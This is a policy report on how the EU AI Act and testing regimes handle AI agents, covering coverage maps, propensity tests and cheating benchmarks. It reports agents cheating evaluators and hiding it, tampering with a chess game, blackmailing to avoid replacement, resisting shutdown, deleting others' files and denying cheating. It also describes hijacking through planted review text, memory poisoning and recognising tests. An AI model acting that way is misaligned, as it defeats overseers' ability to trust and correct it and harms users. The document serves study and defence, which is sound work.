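Under Article 25, as revised by the Omnibus, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the legal duties of a provider. The original provider must then share technical documents, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out adapting the system for high-risk use. This arrangement relies on the manager noticing that a new permission has turned a calendar tool into a regulated system.

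In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines that would catch more of these cases from the start. A general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider consistently excluded high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if the other materials showed that such uses were feasible. Classification is still difficult. In a 2023 study cited by Gardhouse and colleagues, experts could not clearly classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

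An agent can also change a great deal while its purpose stays the same. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) traces to Article 3(23). A change qualifies if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. This gives providers a reason to describe future changes as broadly as possible in that first assessment. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes another way around the rule. A company could steer a model with written prompts instead of retraining it, then argue that it had not substantially modified the system, even if the effect was the same.

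It is also often unclear whether the model or the system has changed. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that the law doesn't settle where a model ends and a system begins, or how much a model must change to count as a new one. The answer determines which company has to comply.

Osmond and Jego think the deeper mistake is to regulate how advanced a model is, since an agent's autonomy comes from the scaffold around the model. But they go too far in calling all of an agent's intermediate steps unforeseeable. They also argue that an agent's instructions and tools strictly limit what it can do. A provider may not be able to predict which steps an agent will take, but it can list the accounts the agent can open, the sums it can spend and the files it can delete, and a regulator can ask for that list.

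### What the Act requires of high-risk agents

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, consistent and robust. Accuracy is easy to define for a system that reads X-rays, because doctors can establish the right answer. Gardhouse and colleagues contrast that system with an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, where no single decision is clearly correct because the agent has to balance efficiency, fairness and local policy.

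In one experiment, Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and managed stock competently, but sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A buyer could not have predicted these results from a single accuracy score.

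Robustness suits agents better, because it concerns how a system behaves when conditions change. But the Act mostly treats it as resistance to technical faults, which providers can achieve with backups and fail-safes. A backup system would not have corrected the pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, which learned to keep margins high at drivers' expense. None of them had broken down, and the harm came from the way they interacted.

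Article 9 suits agents better, since it requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life. But it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by providing technical information. A provider can limit what its own agent does more easily than it can prevent a bad outcome among several companies' agents.

Under Article 14, a person must be able to understand a high-risk system, override it and stop it in a safe state. But an agent may act too quickly for anyone to follow, and may already have sent money or deleted records by the time someone stops it. Gardhouse and colleagues also find a gap between Article 14 and Article 26, which covers deployers, those who use a system under their own authority. The provider must design oversight measures, but they read the Act as not clearly requiring the deployer to put complex ones into practice. Deployers do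 have to monitor the system, suspend it if serious risks appear and assign competent staff. The gap matters because deployers often choose the agent's tools and permissions, and so control much of the risk.

The Act deals with agents best through its rules on the underlying models. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and to reduce systemic risks. Under the EU's code of practice, providers should test models with tools and scaffolds and look for unexpected abilities. Gardhouse and colleagues rate this part fairly highly, but they think many of the safeguards work better against a single harmful request than against an agent that drifts towards a bad strategy over hundreds of steps.

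### Many companies, and harm before release

Several companies usually help build and deploy one agent. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains that each tends to know different things about it. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it. The company that adapts the model for a particular market may have less technical skill. The bank or hospital that uses it knows its own business best but may never hear about the weaknesses. Some risks arise only from the combination of the model, its adaptation and its use, so nobody knows about them until the agent is running.

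Reed and colleagues, whose project Microsoft funds, would keep the bank or hospital primarily responsible but give its suppliers duties that match their knowledge and control. Microsoft supplies AI, so it has an interest in where responsibility falls, though the proposal would add duties for suppliers. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act mostly leaves out the makers of third-party tools. If an agent pays the wrong person through an outside payment service, the service's maker may be neither a model provider nor a system provider under the Act. The two sides then have to rely mainly on contracts to share information.

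Split responsibility also makes it harder to learn from failures. The Act requires providers to report a serious incident once they can link it to their system or model, but the records needed to prove that link may be divided among the model's developer, the toolmaker and the user.

Another problem is that many of the Act's duties start when a company puts a product on the market, but the agents in the OpenAI incident broke into real systems during training and evaluation. The Act does require a developer to notify the AI Office earlier, when it expects a model in training to cross the threshold for systemic risk. But under the code of practice, the detailed report on a model's risks and safeguards is due only by the time of release, and in some cases 15 working days later. A developer could use a model internally for months before then.

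### Does existing law already reach agents?

Some lawyers think the gap is smaller than this suggests. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, argue that lawmakers deliberately left the word "agent" out of the Act to avoid updating the definition with every new design. An agent meets each part of the general definition, and its duties depend on what it does. A customer service agent that handles refunds must follow transparency and data protection rules. If it also helps decide who gets credit, it becomes high-risk. A coding agent may come under the Cyber Resilience Act when its work goes into digital products. Nannini and colleagues therefore advise providers to start with a full inventory of the agent's actions, data, connected systems and affected people.

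They also conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. This may show that the law is working, because it keeps an agent that nobody can oversee out of recruitment or credit decisions, though critics could equally take it as proof that the law doesn't fit agents. The criticism of Article 14 has a similar answer. If nobody can stop an agent safely, perhaps companies should not use it for high-risk work. This defence of the law depends on enforcement, however, and these duties do not apply until December 2027.

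General liability law is already in force and doesn't need a definition of an AI agent. But as Reed and colleagues explain, a person's responsibility for a human agent or a faulty machine usually depends on what they could foresee and which precautions they took. A company that gives an AI agent unlimited access to its bank account could hardly call a large wrong payment unforeseeable. It would have a better defence if the agent had exploited an unknown flaw in another firm's software. Liability therefore works best against careless permissions and less well against surprising behaviour, which most needs monitoring. It also usually applies after the harm, and a court may take years to decide.

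Other scholars doubt that the speed of technology explains the delay. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* argues that the Collingridge dilemma comes from human decisions and institutions and is not a constant of nature. *The Pacing Problem the Collingridge Dilemma Technological Determinism* (2018) lists government dysfunction among the causes of the pacing problem.

The Omnibus is good evidence for this view. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, just over seven months later. The EU can amend the Act quickly when it wants to, though the main purpose of this amendment was to gain more time. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, the amendment also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. That ban took effect in December 2026, about a year after the Omnibus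 was proposed.

The EU also had an alternative to postponement, because the Commission can issue its own binding technical specifications when standards bodies fail to deliver. Writing them would have taken time and scarce experts, but the shortage of experts is also partly a choice. Gardhouse and colleagues estimate that base pay for senior technical staff is $52,000 to $109,000 at the AI Office and $126,000 to $175,000 at UK AISI. The Commission's rules also slow recruitment.

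A quicker law is not always better. If the original deadlines had stood, companies would have faced the high-risk duties in August 2026 without any finished standards. Opponents of the delay also disagree about what should replace it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the Omnibus delayed the Act without fixing it, but the problem she wants to fix is overregulation.

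The Act's wording seems to be a smaller problem for regulating agents than its timing, its staffing and the information regulators receive. Its general duties cover most agents but have real gaps, especially for toolmakers and internal use. Seven months is still about two doublings at the fastest reported rate, so political will would shorten the lag but not eliminate it.

### Faster ways to change the rules

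Officials have several ways to update rules without writing a new law, but most of the quick ones are weak. Guidance is usually the fastest. Officials can use it to explain that a scheduling agent becomes high-risk when it ranks job applicants, but not to create a duty that the law lacks. Even guidance can be late. The Act required guidelines on high-risk systems by 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not publish a draft until May. Nannini and colleagues found that the AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents as of early 2026.

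A code of practice can go into more detail. The EU's code took nine months to write, with more than a thousand people and organisations taking part. By mid-2026, 24 model providers had signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta had refused. Signing is voluntary, but Article 55 binds every provider of a model with systemic risk, so Meta still has to show in another way that it meets the same duties.

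The legal benefit of signing is in dispute. Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the code creates a presumption that a provider complies with the Act. According to the European Parliament's research service, only formal standards can do that, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

Delegated powers produce binding rules reasonably quickly. Parliament lets the Commission change specified details of a law by itself. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and can extend that by another three. Under the AI Act, the Commission can adjust the computing threshold for systemic risk and add high-risk uses. But it can only add uses within the eight areas already listed, so it could not create a new category for agents with access to bank accounts. Officials must also review the evidence for the lists of high-risk uses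 and banned practices every year, though a review does not itself change the lists.

| Route | Speed | Binding force | Best use for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Months | None, but shows how officials read the law | Explaining when new tools or permissions change an agent's legal status |
| Code of practice | 9 months for the EU's code | Voluntary, with binding duties behind it | Test methods and safeguards that need frequent updates |
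| Delegated act | Drafting time, plus 3 to 6 months for objections | Binding, within limits set by the law | Thresholds and lists |
| Scheduled review | Every year for the AI Act's main lists | None until someone acts on it | Finding rules that have gone out of date |
| Technical standard | 41 months from request to the first one | Voluntary, but following it creates a presumption of compliance | Stable requirements, such as record-keeping |
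| Amendment of the law | 7 months for the Omnibus, and 39 for the original Act | Binding | New duties, such as for toolmakers or internal use |

For agents, the most promising arrangement is to set a broad duty in law and put the methods for meeting it in a code or guidance that officials can update. The EU already does this for general-purpose models. Its AI Act requires providers to test for systemic risk using methods that reflect the state of the art, so the tests can improve without a change to the law.

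This works only if the regulator knows the state of the art. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that the requirement will be hard to enforce without timely information about what agents can do. Even without any power to compel, international bodies can help by publishing a dated account of current abilities and tests that a regulator can hold a company to.

An annual report would be too slow for that purpose. If its evidence is three months old on publication, it will be 15 months old just before the next edition. Over those 15 months, time horizons will have grown about 13-fold at the planning figure of one doubling every four months. Quarterly updates with the same lag would keep that growth below threefold.

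## Find the risks that CBRN and cyber tests leave out

Frequent updates help only with risks that somebody measures. An agent can do nothing alarming in any CBRN or cyber test and still pay a forged invoice, because those tests do not cover invoices. A monitoring body can find such gaps with a coverage map that lists the ways an agent could cause harm and the test, if any, that would reveal each one.

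### How to draw up a coverage map

The map starts from existing tests, with one sentence on what each can establish. CBRN tests measure how much a model helps someone do harm, and cyber tests measure whether it can attack when told to. In both cases, a person wants the harm, or a tester plays that person. Neither result depends on which accounts the model will be able to access once a company deploys it.

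The next step is to change these conditions one at a time. For example, nobody might ask for the harmful act, or the agent might hold a company's payment card, read messages from strangers or work beside other firms' agents. Each change brings up risks that the original sentences do not cover. For each risk, the map should record how the harm would come about, how strong the evidence is and which test would catch it. A risk with weak evidence should stay on the map because, as the UN Scientific Panel's *Preliminary Report* warns, it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

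Every entry also needs a date and a person who will check it again, because this job can easily go undone. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for general-purpose models complained that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to scan the frontier of AI development and work out what it meant for the Office.

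Asking how long a harm would take to appear also helps identify overlooked risks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers into a 28-cell grid by the part of the agent system under threat and the time an attack takes. Six cells, or 21%, cover slow or dormant threats to groups of agents, their suppliers and the arrangements for governing them. Chu considers these threats the most severe, but the six cells contain only 6.3% of the research. This share is approximate because Chu alone classified the papers and the search left out most security-conference talks and company advisories.

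### Risks from a single agent

An agent may act beyond its authority or against its instructions. Developers train agents by rewarding finished tasks, so an agent that can't finish a task by permitted means may use unauthorised ones. The UN Scientific Panel links such behaviour to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended work, and reward tampering, in which it interferes with the scoring. The agents in the OpenAI incident, for example, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.

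The evidence that this can happen is strong. The Panel wrote in July 2026 that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions," according to the news outlet Rudaw, which also reported the Panel's finding that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. There is much less evidence on how often agents do such things in ordinary work. Propensity tests address the risk directly, but a model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only during the test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes this kind of behaviour as a major practical challenge for safety testing.

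Cyber tests measure whether an agent can attack other systems, but in agent hijacking the agent is the target. A model reads the user's request, the scaffold's instructions and the results from its tools as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from information. An attacker can therefore hijack the travel agent without a password, by posting a hotel review that ends with a line telling booking agents to forward the guest's latest confirmation email to a certain address. When the agent opens the page while comparing hotels, the model may follow that line as if the traveller had written it, and forward the email from the traveller's account.

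Chu found this kind of misplaced trust behind every surveyed attack on agents' use of tools. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that hijacking follows from connecting models to outside data and tools, and that defences designed for chatbots therefore do not transfer well. For example, a filter that checks users' requests would not flag a request to book a hotel.

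A hijack can also affect unrelated tasks weeks later if the planted text gets into the agent's memory. In one experiment that Chu cites, attackers who could only send queries to an agent got false entries into its memory 98.2% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how often harm followed. Researchers have built benchmarks for hijacking within a single session, but Chu found none for attacks that carry over into later ones.

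Hijacking can make an agent leak data, but an agent can also leak by mistake, for instance by pasting a traveller's whole file into a form that needs only a name. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard with more than 10,000 public servers, according to Zhang and colleagues. An agent reads a tool's description to learn how to use it, so a malicious outside supplier can hide instructions there that make the agent send out private data. Several peer-reviewed papers have studied attacks through MCP. Accidental leaks are harder to count because nobody may notice them. To look for them, a tester can plant a false passport number in the agent's files, give the agent a month of normal errands and search everything it sends out for that number.

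Payments raise a different difficulty, because each step may be within the rules. Suppose the travel agent may read email and spend up to €900, and a forged invoice for an €850 conference fee arrives. If the agent reads it and pays, it has stayed within its permissions, but the traveller has lost the money. Chu treats harm from a combination of authorised actions as a distinctive feature of attacks on agents. A payment can also go wrong without a fraudster, as when Anthropic's vending-machine agent gave away a games console. The evidence is mostly demonstrations and single cases, so nobody can yet estimate losses reliably. A useful test would give agents dummy accounts, mix forged invoices with real ones and report the money lost per thousand tasks, because a pass rate would not distinguish a €5 loss from a €50,000 one.

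### Risks beyond a single agent

Some failures arise only when agents interact, so tests of single agents cannot find them. If a company divides a job among several agents, each may accept messages from the others without checking them, so an attacker who takes over one can spread instructions to the rest. Harm can also arise without an attacker, as with the pricing algorithms at German petrol stations. There are documented cases of both, but little data on how common they are. Casper and Mindermann list adversarial testing of several agents together as a research priority.

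Automating AI research could make all the other entries on the map go out of date faster, because agents that help build better agents shorten the time between generations. According to Casper and Mindermann, developers also increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations, and the people in charge may struggle to verify the result. For example, if an agent writes a faulty safety test for its successor, the successor may pass because of the fault. Capability tests can measure whether an agent is good at research tasks, but not how much of a company's research is already done by agents or how carefully anyone reviews that work. Most of that evidence is inside the companies.

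Finally, harm can cross borders with nobody clearly responsible. Suppose an American company trains a model, a Kenyan start-up builds a booking agent on it, a French firm uses the agent, and the agent wrongly cancels a Japanese hotel's reservations. Each of the four governments might expect another to investigate. The OpenAI incident already involved one company's agents in another company's systems. The UN Scientific Panel also points out that no organisation or country sees enough incidents on its own to identify every emerging pattern.

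No test of a model can measure this risk, because the weakness is in the gaps between institutions. The closest substitute is an exercise in which national authorities trace a simulated incident and record how long they take to find someone who can stop the agent.

| Risk | What CBRN and cyber tests miss | Evidence | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting beyond authority | What the agent does when nobody asks for harm | Strong that it happens, weak on how often | Propensity tests, if the agent does not recognise them |
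| Agent hijacking | The agent as victim of an attack | Strong for demonstrated attacks | Benchmarks for single sessions, none found for later effects |
| Leaking data | What the agent reveals during normal work | Good for attacks, weak for accidents | Planted false data |
| Fraud and unauthorised payments | Harm from permitted steps | Demonstrations and single cases | Dummy accounts and forged invoices |
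| Failures among many agents | Interaction between agents | Documented cases, little data on frequency | Early forms of group testing |
| Automation of AI research | Use of agents inside developers | Mostly held by companies | Capability tests, plus access to internal records |
| Cross-border harm with unclear responsibility | Gaps between institutions | Clear in principle, few cases | Joint exercises between authorities |

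### Why a model's score cannot settle an agent's risk

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel, says in the Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that loss of control requires "a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it". CBRN and cyber scores measure only capability. They leave out the agent's goal and its environment, which includes its permissions, the security of the systems around it and the people who watch it.

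A simple model shows how much this leaves out. Let N be the number of times a company runs an agent in a month, and g the share of runs in which the agent pursues a goal that conflicts with its instructions. Let c be the chance that it has the skill to succeed, and e the chance that the environment lets it through. The expected number of incidents is then:

incidents = N × g × c × e

Suppose two companies each run the same agent 100,000 times a month, with g at one in a thousand and c at one half. The first company requires a person to approve risky steps, which stops all but one in a hundred attempts, so it should expect one incident every two months. The second company has no such check, so it should expect 50 a month, even though its agent has the same test scores.

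The three factors also affect one another. Suppose the first company switches to a better model, which raises c from one half to one. That change alone would double incidents. But according to the UN Scientific Panel, greater capability can also help misaligned systems find loopholes and conceal what they do. If the better model gets past the company's unchanged checks one time in ten, instead of one in a hundred, incidents rise twentyfold, to ten a month.

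Capability tests are still useful. The most reassuring result they can give is that an agent lacks the skill to do serious damage, because its goals and permissions then matter much less. As agents improve, capability tests offer less reassurance, and a monitor then needs propensity tests to estimate g and a record of permissions and safeguards to estimate e.

The formula suits some entries on the map better than others. When someone hijacks an agent, the conflicting goal comes from outside, so g depends on how much hostile material the agent reads. The formula does not work for failures among many agents, because a group can cause harm even when no member has a conflicting goal.

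### What the official lists cover

The EU's code of practice comes closest to using all three factors. Providers of the most capable models must assess four named systemic risks: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. To help them, the European Commission's text lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 features of a model's configuration and surroundings that could create risk. These groups roughly match the Panel's capability, goal and environment. The propensities include lawlessness and "colluding" with other AI systems, which no CBRN or cyber test would measure.

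The code covers less than its lists suggest. It applies to providers of models, not to other companies that build systems from them. Providers may treat new tools as a reason to test a model again, but a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most capable models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. If a start-up's AI travel agent leaked a few hundred passport numbers, the leak would normally fall outside the code, though data protection law would still apply.

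The experts who led the drafting suggested reviewing the code regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. If agents' time horizons double every four months, they would grow 64-fold in two years. The experts also asked the AI Office to issue guidance continuously, and for agents this will probably matter more than the reviews.

Companies that sign the code must each write a safety framework. The framework has to set levels of risk, explain which safeguards apply at each level and estimate when a future model will exceed the highest level reached so far. Those estimates could be very useful to an international body, but the code requires companies to give their frameworks only to the AI Office.

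The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracked biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. It also added several "research" categories, including whether a model can evade safeguards, conceal its abilities or prevent a shutdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Just over a year later, OpenAI's agents evaded safeguards during cyber evaluations. The company had identified the right risk but did not contain it, so a monitor should check which test and which safeguard a company has for each risk on its list.

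In August 2026 OpenAI began rewriting the framework, after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for cyber capability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing needs. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged safeguards by stage. The company isolates models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and guards against both misuse and misalignment after release. Organizing safeguards this way suits agents better than a list of dangerous skills, because the environment changes at each stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but for now OpenAI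 treats full safety cases as an aspiration.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus covers agents most fully but has the least force, because it is a research agenda that no company has to follow. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei acting in a personal capacity. Its Chinese contributors make it a useful complement to the International Network, which China has not joined. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles, among them least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs), traceable identity, interruptibility and multi-agent stability. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that some of these are much easier to put into practice than others, and that methods for groups of agents and for their supply chains are still being researched.

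| Risk | EU code of practice | OpenAI's 2025 framework | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting beyond authority | Part of loss of control | Research category | Priority |
| Agent hijacking | Not on the risk lists by name | Not a tracked category | Priority |
| Leaking data | Privacy, as an example to consider | Not a tracked category | Indirectly, through least privilege |
| Fraud and unauthorised payments | Economic security, as an example to consider | Not a tracked category | Indirectly, through least privilege and human oversight |
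| Failures among many agents | Possible source of risk | Not a tracked category | Priority |
| Automation of AI research | Possible source of risk, and part of loss of control | Tracked category | Priority |
| Cross-border harm with unclear responsibility | Spread across the EU market, but not who is responsible | Not a tracked category | Partly, through traceable identity |

The most surprising omission is agent hijacking. Researchers have demonstrated it many times, but the code, which is backed by binding duties, does not list it as a risk or a source of risk. The AI Office could fill this gap with guidance.

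### Is this just ordinary security?

Some critics think most of these risks are familiar ones under a new name. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that OpenAI's agents did what the company had built them to do. They say OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced its rules weakly, which made harmful shortcuts the logical route. In their view, calling this misalignment shifts blame from the company to the model, and existing liability for corporate misconduct is reason enough to act.

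Much of the evidence supports them. The UN Scientific Panel itself describes the incident's immediate lesson as a failure of basic cybersecurity, and Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Data leaks and bad payments can be described well in ordinary security terms. Spending limits, separate accounts and a second person's approval were standard controls long before AI agents. Unclear responsibility across borders is also an old problem in shipping and online fraud.

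Standard security practices only partly address the hijacking of AI agents. Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs, limits the damage, as it does with any program that someone might take over. Database programmers largely solved a similar problem by sending commands and data separately, but language models still read both as one text, so security teams do not yet have an equivalent fix. They can still make hijacking rarer and less harmful.

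The comparison works least well for agents that act beyond their authority, because an agent, unlike a faulty lock, may try one route after another until something works. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that nobody instructed its agents to target Hugging Face. Tucker and colleagues could reply, perhaps rightly, that the company's incentives led the agents there, but a safety engineer still has to predict where such incentives will lead.

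Product testing also relies on products behaving the same way in the laboratory as in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars did not, because engineers had programmed them to recognise emissions tests. An AI model may learn to recognise tests without being programmed to. Product safety usually assesses one product at a time, which makes it hard to cover failures among many agents. Research automation can also create risks before there is any product to assess.

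Liability helps with all of these risks by giving companies a reason to be careful, but it is less useful for finding a risk that nobody has noticed. Tucker and colleagues quote a passage from the Panel's brief that raises doubts about how courts would establish causation and reasonable care for advanced AI.

Tucker and colleagues also warn against reading an agent's written reasoning as the thoughts of a human-like mind. A coverage map can avoid this by defining each risk as something an observer can check, such as "paid without approval", and leaving out motives. It should also record who set the agent's permissions and who could have stopped it. Otherwise, a monitor could mistake a company's decision to remove a safeguard for a change in the model's behaviour.

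## Test how agents behave, alone and in groups

Once a monitor has defined a risk as a checkable action, such as "paid without approval", a propensity test can estimate how often an agent does it. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on tests that somebody built. Anyone who relies on such scores needs to know how testers get them.

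### How to build the test

In the test with the travel agent, the traveller's card fails and the agent can find a colleague's card number in an old email. The tester runs this several hundred times and counts how often the agent charges the colleague. The tester's choices about each part of the set-up can change that count.

The task should look like the agent's normal work. Testers can adapt a task from records of real use, which contain clutter that is hard to invent, or write one from scratch, which protects users' privacy and gives testers more control. Invented tasks tend to be too tidy. If an inbox holds only three emails and one contains a card number, a capable model may detect that the number was planted. Adding a few hundred ordinary emails would make this less likely.

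The tester then decides how much pressure to put on the agent. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) recounts a 2025 test in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a chess program they could not beat without cheating. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88% of runs, and the older o1-preview tried to in 36% of 123 runs. A test like this produces many examples of cheating from few runs, but it shows how an agent behaves when it has no honest way to succeed. In a gentler version of the card test, the agent could ask the traveller for another card. Running both versions would show how much of the misconduct comes from the pressure.

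What the instructions say about the forbidden act also matters. If they don't mention other people's cards, a developer can argue that the agent misunderstood its authority. An explicit ban removes that excuse, but it may also prevent the behaviour that the tester wants to measure. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) varies how much the instructions reveal about a possible cheat, partly to see whether a warning also prevents cheats that it does not describe. A monitor could similarly run the card test with no rule, with a general rule against unauthorised spending, and with a specific ban on using other people's cards.

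Testers must also make sure that nothing the agent does during a test can cause real harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so testers should use dummy payment cards and a sealed network even when the task seems safe.

The simplest way to score a run is to have a program check which card the agent charged. This is exact and takes few resources, but it catches only what the tester foresaw, so an agent that spent the colleague's airline points instead would pass. People or another AI model can read the whole record and find problems the tester didn't foresee, but both make mistakes. Efroni's solution is to plant known ways to cheat in the tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

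UK AISI uses an AI monitor to check each run's reasoning and actions for cheating. Its staff tested the monitor against cases that people had found by hand, and they treat the results as lower bounds because it may still miss some. CAISI searched the logs of its own agent evaluations with a similar tool and found agents gaming the scoring. Undetected cheating can inflate scores on capability tests, so reading the logs is worthwhile for those tests too.

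Asking an agent how it behaved is not a good way to score a test. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when UK AISI tested five leading models on cyber tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

Finally, the tester checks whether the agent treated the scene as a test. The agent's written reasoning sometimes shows this, but an agent can recognise a test without saying so in writing. A stronger check is to run both a crude and a more realistic version of the same scene. If the agent misbehaves more often in the realistic version, its good behaviour in the crude one probably depended on recognising the test. Testers can also mix test records with records of real use and have another model try to tell them apart. If that model can do so easily, the agent might also have recognised the test.

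### What Gray Swan found

The broadest public comparison of this kind is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan tests each of 20 models in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and runs every variant of a scenario five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheats, averaged across the 25 scenarios.

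| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be due to chance, but small differences in the middle mean little. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank could easily change if Gray Swan ran the test again.

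An average can also hide which scenarios an agent cheats in. An agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario, and never in the other 24, would score 0.8%, the same as an agent that cheated in 0.8% of its runs in every scenario. The owner of the first agent could prevent most of the cheating by keeping it away from one kind of task. Gray Swan publishes its results for each environment, and a monitor should read those before quoting the average.

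The definition of cheating is also broad, covering tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report. This is closer to recklessness than to fooling a scorer, and the remedies differ. Better scoring would stop some tampering, but a limit on which files the agent can delete would have saved the other team's file.

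Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It is preparing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it tests. These ties are a reason to want a second tester, though Gray Swan's results are still more independent than a developer's own.

A model that rarely cheats can still behave badly in other ways. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had the seven lowest cheating rates, but Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to hijacking on Gray Swan's test of agents. A bank whose agent reads customers' emails might reasonably care more about the hijacking result.

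### How many runs are enough

An agent that cheated in 0.8% of a million tasks would cheat 8,000 times. A rate that sounds negligible in a test can therefore matter a great deal when an agent is widely used, and a test needs many runs to rule out even fairly high rates.

Suppose the travel agent completes 300 runs without using the colleague's card. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. An agent with a 1% failure rate would therefore still pass this test about 5% of the time (0.99^300). Under the statistical rule of three, after n runs with no failures, testers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. For 300 runs the limit is 1%, which would still allow 10,000 failures in a million comparable tasks.

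The tester would need 30,000 clean runs to bring the limit down to one in 10,000. At a hypothetical €5 a run, that would cost €150,000 for one model in one scenario. If a new model cheats in 1.6% of runs and its predecessor in 0.8%, a tester needs about 2,900 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

These figures hold only if every run is an independent draw from the same kind of scenario. Repeating one scenario 300 times reveals little about how the agent behaves in others. If an agent never misbehaves in any of 25 different scenarios, the rule of three applies to the scenarios as well, and around 12% of similar scenarios could still make it misbehave. A tester with money for 3,000 runs would usually learn more from 100 scenarios with 30 runs each than from ten scenarios with 300 each, although writing the extra 90 realistic scenarios would be slow.

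More runs do not turn a test rate into a forecast for ordinary use. The tester made the traveller's card fail on purpose, and most cards work. Let s be the share of ordinary tasks that offer a temptation like the one in the test, and r the rate at which the agent gives in to it. The rate in use is then:

rate in use = s × r

If s is 1% and r is 0.8%, a million tasks produce 80 cases instead of 8,000. But a test cannot measure s, which depends on what people use the agent for and which accounts it can open. Real work also contains temptations no tester thought of, and these add cases the formula leaves out. The figure of 8,000 is therefore neither a forecast nor an upper limit.

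Comparing models is more useful than looking at the rates themselves. An agent that cheats in 63% of a varied set of test scenarios is very likely to cheat more often in similar real work than one that cheats in 1%, even if nobody can say how often either will do it. To estimate how many incidents to expect, a monitor has to combine test results with usage data.

### When a model plays to the grader

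The best-known propensity studies of 2025 tested models in staged scenarios. Anthropic put models in a fictional company where they could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and Palisade gave models a chance to interfere with their own shutdown. Some models resorted to blackmail and some interfered with their shutdown, but critics could fairly object that the scenarios were contrived and left the models few other ways to pursue their goals.

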